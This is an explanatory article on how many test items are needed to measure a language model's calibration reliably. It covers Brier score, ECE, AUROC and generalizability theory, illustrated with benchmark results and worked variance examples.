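# How many items it takes to measure a language model's calibration reliably

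## What a calibration score measures and why it varies

A language model can give each of its answers a confidence, which is a probability that the answer is right. The model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.7 should be correct. Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that gets only half its questions right is perfectly calibrated if it gives every answer a confidence of 0.5. If it gets 90% right but gives every answer a confidence of 1, it is overconfident.

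A single answer cannot show calibration. Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that an answer given with 0.7 confidence is always off, by 0.3 if it is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong. But ten such answers are perfectly calibrated if seven of them are right. Every calibration score is therefore an average over a set of questions that someone chose.

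### Ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten items, where an item is one question and a rule for marking the response. Each outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Item | Confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
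| 8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Mean | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.244 |

At 0.9 confidence, the model got four of five right, which is close. At 0.7 it got only one of three right. At 0.4 it got one of two right, so its confidence there was slightly too low.

### Where the confidences come from

The simplest way to get a model's confidence in an answer is to ask for it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show the model the question and its own full response, ask for a number from 0 to 100, and divide by 100. Other studies ask for the answer and the number in a single reply. Both methods measure stated confidence. They work with any model that accepts a prompt, and they tend to produce round numbers.

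Token confidence is instead calculated from the probabilities a language model computes for each candidate token (a word or part of a word) as it writes one token at a time. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) take the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so that an answer does not score lower just because it is longer. The score also depends on the text that precedes the answer. A variant called P(True) shows the model its proposed answer, offers the options "A. True" and "B. False", and takes the probability of the token A. Most providers of leading commercial models do not release these probabilities.

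In the remaining method, repetition, Yang and colleagues have the model answer the same question ten times and use the share of answers that agree with the first as its confidence. The share includes the first answer itself, so this confidence never falls below 0.1.

These methods can give quite different results for the same model. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared them on the same 100 trivia questions and found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement with three further answers did. For four of one model's nine errors, all three further answers repeated the mistake. A calibration score therefore depends on both the model and the method used to read its confidence, and it is hard to interpret if the method isn't reported.

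### Four metrics

Write $c_i$ for the confidence on item $i$, $y_i$ for the outcome and $N$ for the number of items. The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)$$

For the table, the gap is 0.74 − 0.60 = 0.14. A positive gap means overconfidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, applied this measure to eleven models from 2024 and 2025 and found a mean stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The gap can understate miscalibration because opposite errors cancel. In the table, underconfidence in the answers at 0.4 offsets some of the overconfidence in those at 0.7.

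Expected calibration error (ECE) stops the cancelling between confidence levels. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, takes the absolute difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin $b$ by its number of answers $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

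The table fills three bins:

$$0.5 \times |0.80 - 0.9| + 0.3 \times |0.33 - 0.7| + 0.2 \times |0.50 - 0.4| = 0.05 + 0.11 + 0.02 = 0.18$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. It also depends on where the bin edges fall, and it comes out too high when there are few items.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

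$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is the mean of the table's last column, 0.244, and lower is better. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) explains that it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. ECE lacks this property, so a model can push it towards zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

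AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. The table has six right and four wrong answers, which make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 16.5 of them, counting ties as half, so the AUROC is 16.5/24, or about 0.69.

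AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Subtracting 0.14 from every confidence in the table removes the gap and lowers ECE to about 0.14, but AUROC stays at 0.69. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the extreme case of a respondent who puts 100% on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one, and so has perfect discrimination but terrible calibration. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) gives the opposite case, a model with 30% accuracy that reports 30% confidence on every item, so its ECE is near zero and its AUROC is at chance.

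The ranking of two models can therefore change with the metric. Suppose a second model gets the same six items right as the model in the table but gives a confidence of 0.6 every time. The second model has a better ECE (0 against 0.18) and a slightly better Brier score (0.240 against 0.244), but a worse AUROC (0.50 against 0.69). The ranking of two ways of reading confidence from the same answers can also change with the metric. Kim and Kang compared stated confidence with token confidence over 20 combinations of model and dataset. When they read the token probabilities after the bare question, token confidence had the better average ECE (0.309 against 0.433), but stated confidence had the better average AUROC (0.702 against 0.568).

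ECE and the Brier score also depend on accuracy. Yang and colleagues consider a model that gives every answer the same confidence $q$ and has accuracy $a$. If $a$ is below $q$, ECE equals $q - a$, and the Brier score equals $q^2 + a(1-2q)$. When $q = 0.9$, raising accuracy from 0.6 to 0.8 cuts ECE from 0.30 to 0.10 and the Brier score from 0.33 to 0.17, even though the model's confidence is unchanged. In 40 comparisons of stronger with weaker models, they found that larger accuracy advantages tended to accompany larger ECE advantages (the correlation between the two differences was −0.67, which is negative because lower ECE is better). A better calibration score can therefore mean that a model judges its own answers better, or only that it makes fewer mistakes.

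### The same model, another score

If item 5 had been a different question, which the model also answered with 0.9 confidence but got right, the gap would have shrunk from 0.14 to 0.04 and the Brier score from 0.244 to 0.164. ECE would have stayed at 0.18, because the model's confidence in the top bin would have gone from 0.1 too high to 0.1 too low. If item 7 had instead been a question the model got right, ECE would have fallen to 0.08. The model is the same in all three cases. Lane makes the general point that the calculation of a metric is usually deterministic once the dataset is fixed, but the dataset is itself a random draw.

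Calibration scores vary with the questions, but also for other reasons. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence again in equivalent words, which changed the confidence values by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. Repeating an identical test also gives a new score whenever the model picks its tokens with some randomness, as most models do in ordinary use.

Subject matter can change a score more than any of these. Michael and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.05 for Claude Sonnet 4 on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and 0.45 on HaluEval, where the model rates ready-made answers of which about half are false. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.15 on SciQ and 0.02 on HaluEval. Claude Sonnet 4 would therefore appear better calibrated than o3 in a test on SciQ alone, and worse in a test on HaluEval alone. o3 was underconfident on SciQ, where it got 98% of the questions right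 at a mean confidence of 83%.

Honesty scores, which measure how closely a model's assertions agree with what it otherwise treats as true, vary for the same reason. They are also averages over a limited set of items, usually written scenarios, so a different set would give a different score.

### A ranking from 200 questions

Developers seldom publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, so comparisons have to come from outside benchmarks. In *Confidence Bench*, for example, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, fifty in each of four categories. One category is spatial reasoning, and another is arithmetic in which a single slip gives a plausible wrong answer. A third is recall of particular words from well-known books, such as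 the fifth word of a given chapter of a Harry Potter novel. The last consists of questions that nobody could answer without having been at a particular place and time, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

Each question ended with the same request for a letter from A to D and a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100. Each model was run on the full set three times. When a model refused or gave an unreadable reply, the scoring rule substituted a random letter at 25% confidence. Such a guess has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, which serves as the baseline.

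These are some of the results, as means over the three runs with the standard deviation between runs:

| Model | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 ± 0.006 | 0.760 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 ± 0.012 | 0.827 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 ± 0.006 | 0.766 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.121 ± 0.010 | 0.758 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Low | 0.141 ± 0.016 | 0.749 | 0.078 |
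| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 ± 0.006 | 0.745 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 ± 0.003 | 0.708 | 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 ± 0.005 | 0.673 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 ± 0.017 | 0.553 | 0.344 |

The ranking depends on the metric, since Claude Opus 4.5 beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the Brier score but loses to it on ECE. A more important problem for the ranking is that the ± covers only the spread over three runs of the same 200 questions in the same wording, so it doesn't show how the scores would change with 200 other questions. The 600 responses per model are therefore weaker evidence than responses to 600 different questions would be.

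Two hundred items is a respectable test size by the field's standards. GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of expert-level science questions, has 198. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note in *Metacognition in LLMs* that experiments in which commercial models beat people at telling their own right answers from wrong ones tend to use very few examples, sometimes under 50.

### Three decisions

Whether 200 items are enough depends on what a reader uses the table for, and at least three uses have different requirements.

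Someone may want to know a model's level, such as whether the Brier score of Claude Opus 4.6 on questions like these is really about 0.10. Anything that pushes the score up or down then counts as error, including a set of questions that happens to be easy for every model. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on measuring the reliability of ratings that language models produce, calls this absolute error and links it to cut-off scores and to comparisons across studies that used different prompts. The benchmark's finding that five of the 15 models do worse than the random baseline depends on each model's level. Some of the margins are thin. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 fall on opposite sides of the baseline of 0.1875, and each is within 0.005 of it.

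All 15 models answered the same questions, so a set that was harder for all of them by the same amount would not change their ranking. Questions that are hard for some models and not others can change it, and the tutorial calls this kind of variation relative error. How much relative error a ranking can tolerate depends on how far apart the models' scores are. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, is unlikely to leave last place. The five GPT-5 variants all score between 0.117 and 0.141, so their order could change much more easily.

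A claim of improvement typically compares a new version with its predecessor, and the difference is often small. The Brier score fell by 0.046 from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 while accuracy rose by only 0.015, so extra right answers are unlikely to explain most of the gain. The evidence that more reasoning effort improves calibration within the GPT-5 family is weaker. Standard and High beat Low by 0.024 and 0.020, but High, which uses the most effort, scored 0.004 worse than Standard. Lane observes that statistical tests comparing two models' calibration are much less common than tests of a single model, because it is hard to work out what differences chance alone would produce.

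So the same 200 questions have to support a claim about the level of calibration, a ranking of 15 models, and differences ranging from 0.004 to 0.264. How well they support these depends on how much of each score comes from the model and how much comes from the questions, the wording, the run and the choice of subjects. Three passes through one set of questions cannot separate these sources.

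## Generalizability theory: splitting a score's variance by source

Generalizability theory, which comes from educational and psychological testing, separates the sources of variance in a score. Older test theory treated an observed score as a true score plus a single error term. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, describes generalizability theory as an extension that uses analysis of variance to split that error into components. Most of its basic ideas date from technical reports of 1960 and 1961, and Lee Cronbach and three colleagues gave the first full account in a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*.

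A generalizability analysis has two stages. In a G-study (G for generalizability), an investigator collects scores under varied conditions and estimates the variance components, which are the amounts of variance each source adds. In a D-study (D for decision), the investigator uses these components to calculate how reliable a planned test would be, without collecting new data.

Brennan's *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (1992) illustrates this with a writing test in which people write essays on several topics and several raters mark every essay. Scores differ because some people write better, some topics are harder, some raters are stricter, and some people do unusually well on particular topics. In the example, the person-by-topic variance component is 0.15 and the person-by-rater component is 0.04, so adding topics would improve reliability more than adding raters.

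### The object of measurement and the facets

The object of measurement is whatever the scores are supposed to tell apart, which is the person in the writing test and the language model in a calibration benchmark. The facets are the conditions that could have been different, here mainly the items, prompts and seeds.

What counts as error depends on the object of measurement. *Measured or Real?* (2026) treats the item as the object and examines how well a model's answers measure each item's difficulty for that model. With one prompt configuration, reliability was at most 0.65 for all 15 models. Averaging over 32 configurations raised it to at least 0.85 for every model that performed above chance. These figures are useful for grading questions by difficulty, but they do not estimate how reliably a benchmark ranks models.

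The conditions in a test usually stand for a larger set, which Brennan calls a universe. A model's universe score is its average over every item, prompt and run that the investigator would have accepted. People can reasonably disagree about what belongs in that universe. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* limits it to prompts with the same meaning, so a paraphrase counts as another prompt, but a wording that adds a criterion counts as a different instrument.

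Two facets are crossed if every condition of one occurs with every condition of the other. Models and items were crossed in Confidence Bench, where all 15 models answered the same 200 questions. A facet is nested in another if each of its conditions occurs with only one condition of the other. Seeds are nested, because the second run of one model on one item shares only the label "second" with the second run of another model on another item. *Brittlebench* (2026) nests prompts within items by giving each item its own set of altered wordings, so its design cannot separate a wording's effect on all items from its effect on one item. Brennan recommends crossing all facets in the G-study if possible, because crossed data can be used to predict the reliability of a nested test, but the reverse is often impossible.

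A facet is random if a repeat of the test would draw new conditions from the universe, and fixed if it would reuse the same ones. Fixing a facet raises reliability because the score no longer has to generalize to other conditions. In the writing example, three topics and two raters give a coefficient of 0.74 if topics are random and 0.88 if they are fixed, but the 0.88 applies only to those three topics.

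Items in a calibration benchmark should nearly always be treated as random, because hardly anyone cares about the particular questions it contains. The right treatment of prompts depends on how the result will be used. A company that will only ever use one prompt can treat prompts as fixed, but a general claim that one model is better calibrated than another requires treating them as random.

### The variance model

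Write $X_{mips}$ for the score of model $m$ on item $i$ with prompt $p$ and seed $s$. For the Brier score this is one squared difference. With models, items and prompts all crossed, and seeds nested in each combination, the linear model is:

$$X_{mips} = \mu + \nu_m + \nu_i + \nu_p + \nu_{mi} + \nu_{mp} + \nu_{ip} + \nu_{mip} + \nu_{s:mip}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, and each $\nu$ is a deviation that averages to zero. The benchmark is meant to measure the model effect $\nu_m$. The item effect $\nu_i$ is positive for a question on which models generally get a bad Brier score, and the prompt effect $\nu_p$ is positive for a wording with which they generally get a bad score.

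The next four terms are interactions. The model-by-item term $\nu_{mi}$ covers cases like a question that one model gets confidently wrong while the others answer it easily. The model-by-prompt term $\nu_{mp}$ covers a wording that makes one model more overconfident than the others. The item-by-prompt term $\nu_{ip}$ covers a wording that suits some questions better than others, whichever model is answering. The three-way term $\nu_{mip}$ covers whatever is peculiar to one model on one item with one prompt. The last term is random variation between runs, plus any error the design leaves unexplained.

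Because the effects are uncorrelated, the variance of a single score is the sum of eight components, $\sigma^2_m$, $\sigma^2_i$ and so on. Brennan stresses that this decomposition does not require normally distributed scores, which helps here because squared differences tend to be mostly near zero, with a few close to 1.

Generalizability theory requires a score for each response. The Brier score and the overconfidence gap are averages of such scores, so the theory applies to them directly. Expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC are defined only for a whole set of answers, so they need other methods.

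### Error in a ranking and error in a level

Suppose models A and B answer the same item with the same prompt. The difference between their scores is:

$$X_A - X_B = (\nu_A - \nu_B) + (\nu_{Ai} - \nu_{Bi}) + (\nu_{Ap} - \nu_{Bp}) + (\nu_{Aip} - \nu_{Bip}) + (\nu_{s:Aip} - \nu_{s:Bip})$$

When two models are compared on the same items and prompts, the item, prompt and item-by-prompt effects are the same for both, so they cancel in the difference between the scores. Only the model effect and its interactions with items and prompts can change which model ranks higher.

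Averaging over more conditions shrinks each remaining term. For a test with $n_i$ items, $n_p$ prompts and $n_s$ seeds for each combination, the relative error variance, which is the error that matters for a ranking, is:

$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mp}}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mip}}{n_i n_p} + \frac{\sigma^2_s}{n_i n_p n_s}$$

Nothing cancels in a claim about one model's level, so the absolute error variance adds the other three components:

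$$\sigma^2_\Delta = \sigma^2_\delta + \frac{\sigma^2_i}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_p}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma^2_{ip}}{n_i n_p}$$

Each kind of error has its own coefficient. The generalizability coefficient $G$ is for ranks, and the dependability coefficient $\Phi$ is for levels:

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_\delta} \qquad\qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_\Delta}$$

$G$ and $\Phi$ both range from 0 to 1, and $\Phi$ is never larger than $G$. Brennan interprets $G$ as roughly the correlation between scores from two versions of the test, each with its own random draw of conditions.

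The names are not entirely standard. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, first uses "generalizability coefficient" for the model's share of the total variance, which includes variance from item difficulty, and later for the ratio above. The two values can differ greatly, so it helps to check the denominator before comparing published coefficients.

The item effect may well be large for calibration. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) split models' stated confidence into shared and individual factors, and found that a model's estimates of question difficulty predicted another model's performance about as well as its own. If the same questions are hard for different models, and their confidence reflects that difficulty to a similar degree, much of the variation in their item scores is shared and does not affect their ranking.

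### A worked example with invented components

The components in this table are invented. They describe item-level Brier scores, and the third column shows how much each contributes to the variance of a model's mean score over 200 items with one prompt and one seed.

| Source | Component | Contribution to the mean score | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | Real differences |
| Item | 0.02 | 0.0001 | Error in levels |
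| Model-by-item | 0.03 | 0.00015 | Error in ranks and levels |
| Prompt | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | Error in levels |
| Model-by-prompt | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | Error in ranks and levels |
| Item-by-prompt | 0.002 | 0.00001 | Error in levels |
| Three-way | 0.01 | 0.00005 | Error in ranks and levels |
| Seed | 0.02 | 0.0001 | Error in ranks and levels |

The relative error variance is 0.00015 + 0.0002 + 0.00005 + 0.0001 = 0.0005. The three remaining terms bring the absolute error variance to 0.00071. The coefficients are then:

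$$G = \frac{0.0009}{0.0009 + 0.0005} \approx 0.64 \qquad\qquad \Phi = \frac{0.0009}{0.0009 + 0.00071} \approx 0.56$$

So about 36% of the variance between the models' observed scores is error. If another team tested the same models with 200 new items and a new wording, its scores would correlate with the first set at about 0.64. In Brier points, the standard deviation of the models' universe scores is 0.03. The standard error of each score is 0.022 when the scores are used to rank models and 0.027 when they are used to estimate each model's level.

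These sizes are at least plausible. They imply a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs of the same 200 items, which is within the range of 0.003 to 0.017 in the Confidence Bench results given earlier. They also imply a standard deviation of about 0.037 in observed scores across models, which is close to the 0.034 for the eight best models in that table.

Real differences between models make up only about 1% of the variance of a single response in the example. Small shares are normal at this level. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) decomposed the variance of 350,000 scores that language-model judges gave to AI systems' responses. The system accounted for 4.1% to 4.5% of the variance on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, two well-known sets of open-ended requests. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that item difficulty and interactions involving the system were the main sources of variance on reasoning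 benchmarks. Repeat effects, meaning shifts in a whole run, accounted for at most 1.2%. About a quarter of the variance remained unexplained, and random variation in individual answers would mostly be part of that share.

The model-by-prompt component contributes most to ranking error, although it is the second smallest in the table. Dividing by 200 items cuts the model-by-item component from 0.03 to 0.00015, but with only one prompt the model-by-prompt component stays at 0.0002. A D-study is useful mainly because results like this are hard to guess from the raw components.

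The same components give different coefficients if the claim changes. With the prompt fixed, the model-by-prompt component counts as a real difference between models, and $G$ rises to (0.0009 + 0.0002)/0.0014, or about 0.79. If the items are fixed too, only the seed component counts as error, and $G$ is 0.93. Running the same 200 items twice with the same prompt and correlating the scores would give this last value.

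$G$ also depends on whether all the models answer the same items. If each model answered its own random 200 items, item difficulty would no longer cancel, and $G$ would fall from 0.64 to 0.60. Comparisons of scores from different benchmarks are even less reliable, because the benchmarks draw their items from different universes.

$G$ also depends on which models are compared. The Brier scores of those eight best Confidence Bench models have a variance of 0.0012. With the invented components and three runs per model, error would account for 0.00043 of this, giving a $G$ of about 0.63. Adding Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored far worse than the rest, raises the variance to 0.0068 and $G$ to about 0.94, although the other eight scores are no more precise. Conversely, Anand found that restricting the comparison to ten current frontier models cut the system's share of the variance to between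 1.9% and 4.2% on three of four item sets. A high coefficient from a mix of strong and weak models is therefore poor evidence that the strong ones are ranked correctly.

### The Spearman-Brown formula

There is an older and simpler way to predict what a longer test would achieve. If a test has reliability $\rho$, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a test $k$ times as long:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

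A benchmark of 50 items with a reliability of 0.80 would reach 0.89 with 100 items and 0.94 with 200. The higher the reliability already is, the more items it takes to raise it further. Brennan calculates that raising reliability from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 22% more items, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 111% more.

The Spearman-Brown formula and the D-study give the same coefficient when items are the only facet, but they differ when there is a second facet, because the formula assumes that adding items reduces all of the error. In the invented example, Spearman-Brown predicts that going from 200 to 1,000 items would raise the coefficient from 0.64 to 0.90, while the D-study gives 0.78. The model-by-prompt term stays at 0.0002 however many items the benchmark adds, which keeps $G$ below 0.82. Anand derives the same kind of ceiling for benchmarks that rely on one judge, where adding items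 does not reduce the interaction between systems and judges.

Spearman-Brown is still useful for split-half reliability, which is the correlation across models between scores from two halves of the items. Each half is half as long as the test, so researchers usually apply the formula with $k = 2$. In the invented example, two halves of 100 items with the same prompt would correlate at 0.65, which the formula raises to 0.79. This equals the coefficient for a fixed prompt, whereas the coefficient for a random prompt is 0.64. Both halves share the wording, so a model that does unusually well with that wording does so in both, which raises the correlation. Split-half figures for models that all saw one prompt are best read as applying to that prompt.

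### Estimating the components

The classical method uses mean squares. Take the simplest case, where each model answers each item once. The mean square for models, $MS_m$, is the variance of the models' average scores multiplied by $n_i$. These averages vary because the models really differ, but also because of leftover interaction and noise, so the expected value of $MS_m$ is $\sigma^2_{mi} + n_i\sigma^2_m$, where $\sigma^2_{mi}$ here includes the noise. The mean square for the leftover, $MS_{mi}$, estimates $\sigma^2_{mi}$ alone. Subtracting one from the other isolates the model component:

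$$\hat\sigma^2_m = \frac{MS_m - MS_{mi}}{n_i}$$

With prompts as a second crossed facet, and one seed, the formula has more terms but the same logic:

$$\hat\sigma^2_m = \frac{MS_m - MS_{mi} - MS_{mp} + MS_{mip}}{n_i n_p}$$

An exercise in Brennan's module has 100 people, five essay topics and six raters. The four mean squares are 6.20, 1.60, 0.26 and 0.16, so the person variance component is (6.20 − 1.60 − 0.26 + 0.16)/30 = 0.15.

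Because these estimates are differences, they can be negative, even though a true variance cannot. If the first mean square in the exercise had been 1.50, the estimate would have been −0.007. Analysts usually set negative estimates to zero. A negative estimate normally means that the component is small or that the study was too small to measure it.

Mixed models are now more common. They treat each facet and interaction as a random effect and estimate the variance components that best fit the data, usually by restricted maximum likelihood (REML). Standard software keeps the estimates at zero or above. In the worked example of *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, REML and mean squares gave the same components to three decimal places. REML can also handle missing scores, which matters for language models because some replies are unreadable. Deleting 3% of the scores at random changed no component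 by more than 0.001.

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution for each variance component and returns a range of plausible values as well as a best estimate. Stanford AIMS Lab demonstrates this with simulated models that answer each item once, right or wrong. The range for how much the models differ in ability is wide because a single right-or-wrong answer is weak evidence.

All these methods work poorly when a facet has few conditions. The tutorial's example has four prompts and three models as raters. The estimated prompt component is 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. The interval for the rater component runs from 0.020 to 4.136, so its upper end is about 200 times its lower end. The tutorial recommends six to ten prompts, which take little effort to write.

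Extra models are harder to find, and in a calibration benchmark the model component represents the real differences. In the invented example, a G-study of 15 models would give a 95% interval for $G$ of roughly 0.33 to 0.86, even if it measured the error variance perfectly and the models' scores were normally distributed. Anand had the same problem with 42 systems, where the interval for the system component was more than 100% of the estimate, while a measure of precision that used only the error components had an interval of about ±7%. It is therefore safer to rely on a G-study's error variances than on its coefficients.

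A study that runs each combination of model and item only once can't separate a model's lasting weakness on an item from an unlucky response. If a model gets a Brier score of 0.81 on an item that every other model answers well, either could be the cause. *DEPART* (2026), which compares seven models over about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages, leaves out the three-way interaction for this reason.

The mix-up does no harm if the planned test will also use one run, since both parts then shrink together as items increase. It matters when deciding whether to add more runs. With one prompt and one run, the invented example would have a combined variance of 0.03 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.06, of which only the 0.02 is variation between runs. An analyst who attributed all of it to run noise would expect five runs to raise the coefficient for that prompt from 0.79 to 0.95, but it would rise only to 0.83.

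Part of the interaction between models and items is certainly more than noise. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that if the interaction follows a pattern, a statistical model of that pattern should predict responses it has not seen, even without repeated runs. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) tested this on right and wrong answers from 100 language models. Adding a two-dimensional map of which models suit which items cut the log loss on held-out responses from 0.354 to 0.332, with an improvement in all ten splits. This test does not measure the size of the interaction for calibration scores, and it would miss any interaction that follows no pattern.

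Repeated runs also have to generate new responses. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the judges was storing replies, and at first 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies. The estimated run noise was zero until Anand noticed the repeated response identifiers.

### G-studies that involve language models

Most G-studies in this area treat language models as raters. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (November 2026) works through an example with 120 short texts by learners of English. Each of three models rates every text five times with each of four prompts, for 7,200 ratings in all. The data are simulated, so the results illustrate the method and don't describe any real model.

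Repeated runs of one configuration (one model with one prompt) agreed very well, with a median of 0.93 on a standard agreement measure. But $G$ for a single configuration was 0.74 and $\Phi$ was 0.67. The largest source of error was disagreement among the three models about which texts were better. Extra runs helped least. Five runs of one configuration raised $G$ only to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. Similarly, five runs would raise $G$ in the invented calibration example only from 0.64 to 0.68.

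*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) compared human and AI raters on real student writing. With two tasks and two raters, $G$ was 0.81 for the humans and 0.71 for the AI.

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) is closer in form to a calibration study because it decomposes a squared error. Hardy and Kim asked 16 models to rate transcripts of mathematics lessons, and took the squared difference between each standardised rating and a measure of how much the teacher's pupils had learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15% of the variation in this error. Much of the rest was common to the models. They observed each combination of the four factors only once, so they could not separate the four-way interaction from noise.

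As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a G-study of language-model calibration. The closest work reports reliability for related scores. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measured AUROC for 33 models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and found a split-half correlation of 0.868. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.93 for the full set. That result is encouraging, but AUROC is not a calibration score, and the split-half correlation doesn't account for any error from the choice of prompt.

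*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) reports a lower split-half correlation across 20 models: 0.51, or 0.68 after the Spearman-Brown correction. The halves were different groups of tasks rather than random halves of one item set, so some of the disagreement between them probably comes from models being good at different things.

*The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) reran identical tests and got correlations of 1.00 for models with deterministic output and 0.929 for others. It calls these figures "code-stability", which is accurate because no item or wording changed between runs.

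*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) used a mixed model, as a G-study would, with the language model as a random effect and the dataset, prompt and confidence format as fixed effects. But it mostly analysed AUROC values for whole datasets, so it could not estimate the variance due to items.

A shortage of suitable data probably explains the gap. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes that studies rarely report calibration and robustness to prompt changes for the same models on the same examples. A full G-study would need both, with every model answering the same items under several prompts, at least twice per prompt.

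## Item counts for the Brier score, the overconfidence gap and AUROC

In the simplest test to plan, one model answers each item once, with one prompt. The model's score would change with a different set of items, and the standard error measures the typical size of that change. More items reduce the standard error, but the number needed depends on the metric.

### The Brier score and the overconfidence gap

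The Brier score and the overconfidence gap are both averages of item scores, so the same formula gives the standard error of each:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the item scores and $n$ is the number of items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, justifies the formula by treating a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set. If the draws are independent, the sum of $n$ scores has variance $ns^2$, so their mean has variance $ns^2/n^2 = s^2/n$. The standard error is the square root of this variance, so halving it takes four times as many items. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, and this distance is the margin of error.

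Item scores vary because the items differ and because the model's responses are partly random. A single run includes both kinds of variation, so calculating the standard error doesn't require separating them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises benchmarks whose only measure of noise is the spread between repeated runs, which leaves out the variation between items.

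In the previous section's invented example, five variance components apply to each item when one model answers with one prompt: item (0.02), model-by-item (0.03), item-by-prompt (0.002), three-way (0.01) and seed (0.02). They total 0.082, so the standard error of the Brier score is $\sqrt{0.082/200} \approx 0.020$ with 200 items and about 0.009 with 1,000. The earlier figure of 0.027 for a model's level was higher because it included the choice of prompt, which adds 0.0003 to the squared standard error regardless of the number of items.

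Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each differ from the random baseline in Confidence Bench by less than 0.005, which is far smaller than a standard error of 0.020. If their item scores vary as in the example, 200 items are too few to show whether either model beats the baseline, and averaging three runs lowers the standard error only to about 0.019. A margin of error of 0.005 would require about 12,600 items with one run.

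Leaderboards often publish a mean without the item scores. A reader can still calculate an upper limit on the standard error. The squared differences lie between 0 and 1, so their variance cannot exceed $B(1-B)$, where $B$ is the Brier score. For Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.103 on 200 items, the limit on the standard error is 0.021. For right-or-wrong scores, the same formula gives the exact variance. Miller notes that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models also used this formula for fractional scores, which tends to make error bars too wide.

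For the gap, the item score is $c_i - y_i$. The mean of its square is the Brier score, so the variance follows from two figures that a benchmark may already publish:

$$s^2_{\text{gap}} = \text{Brier} - \text{gap}^2$$

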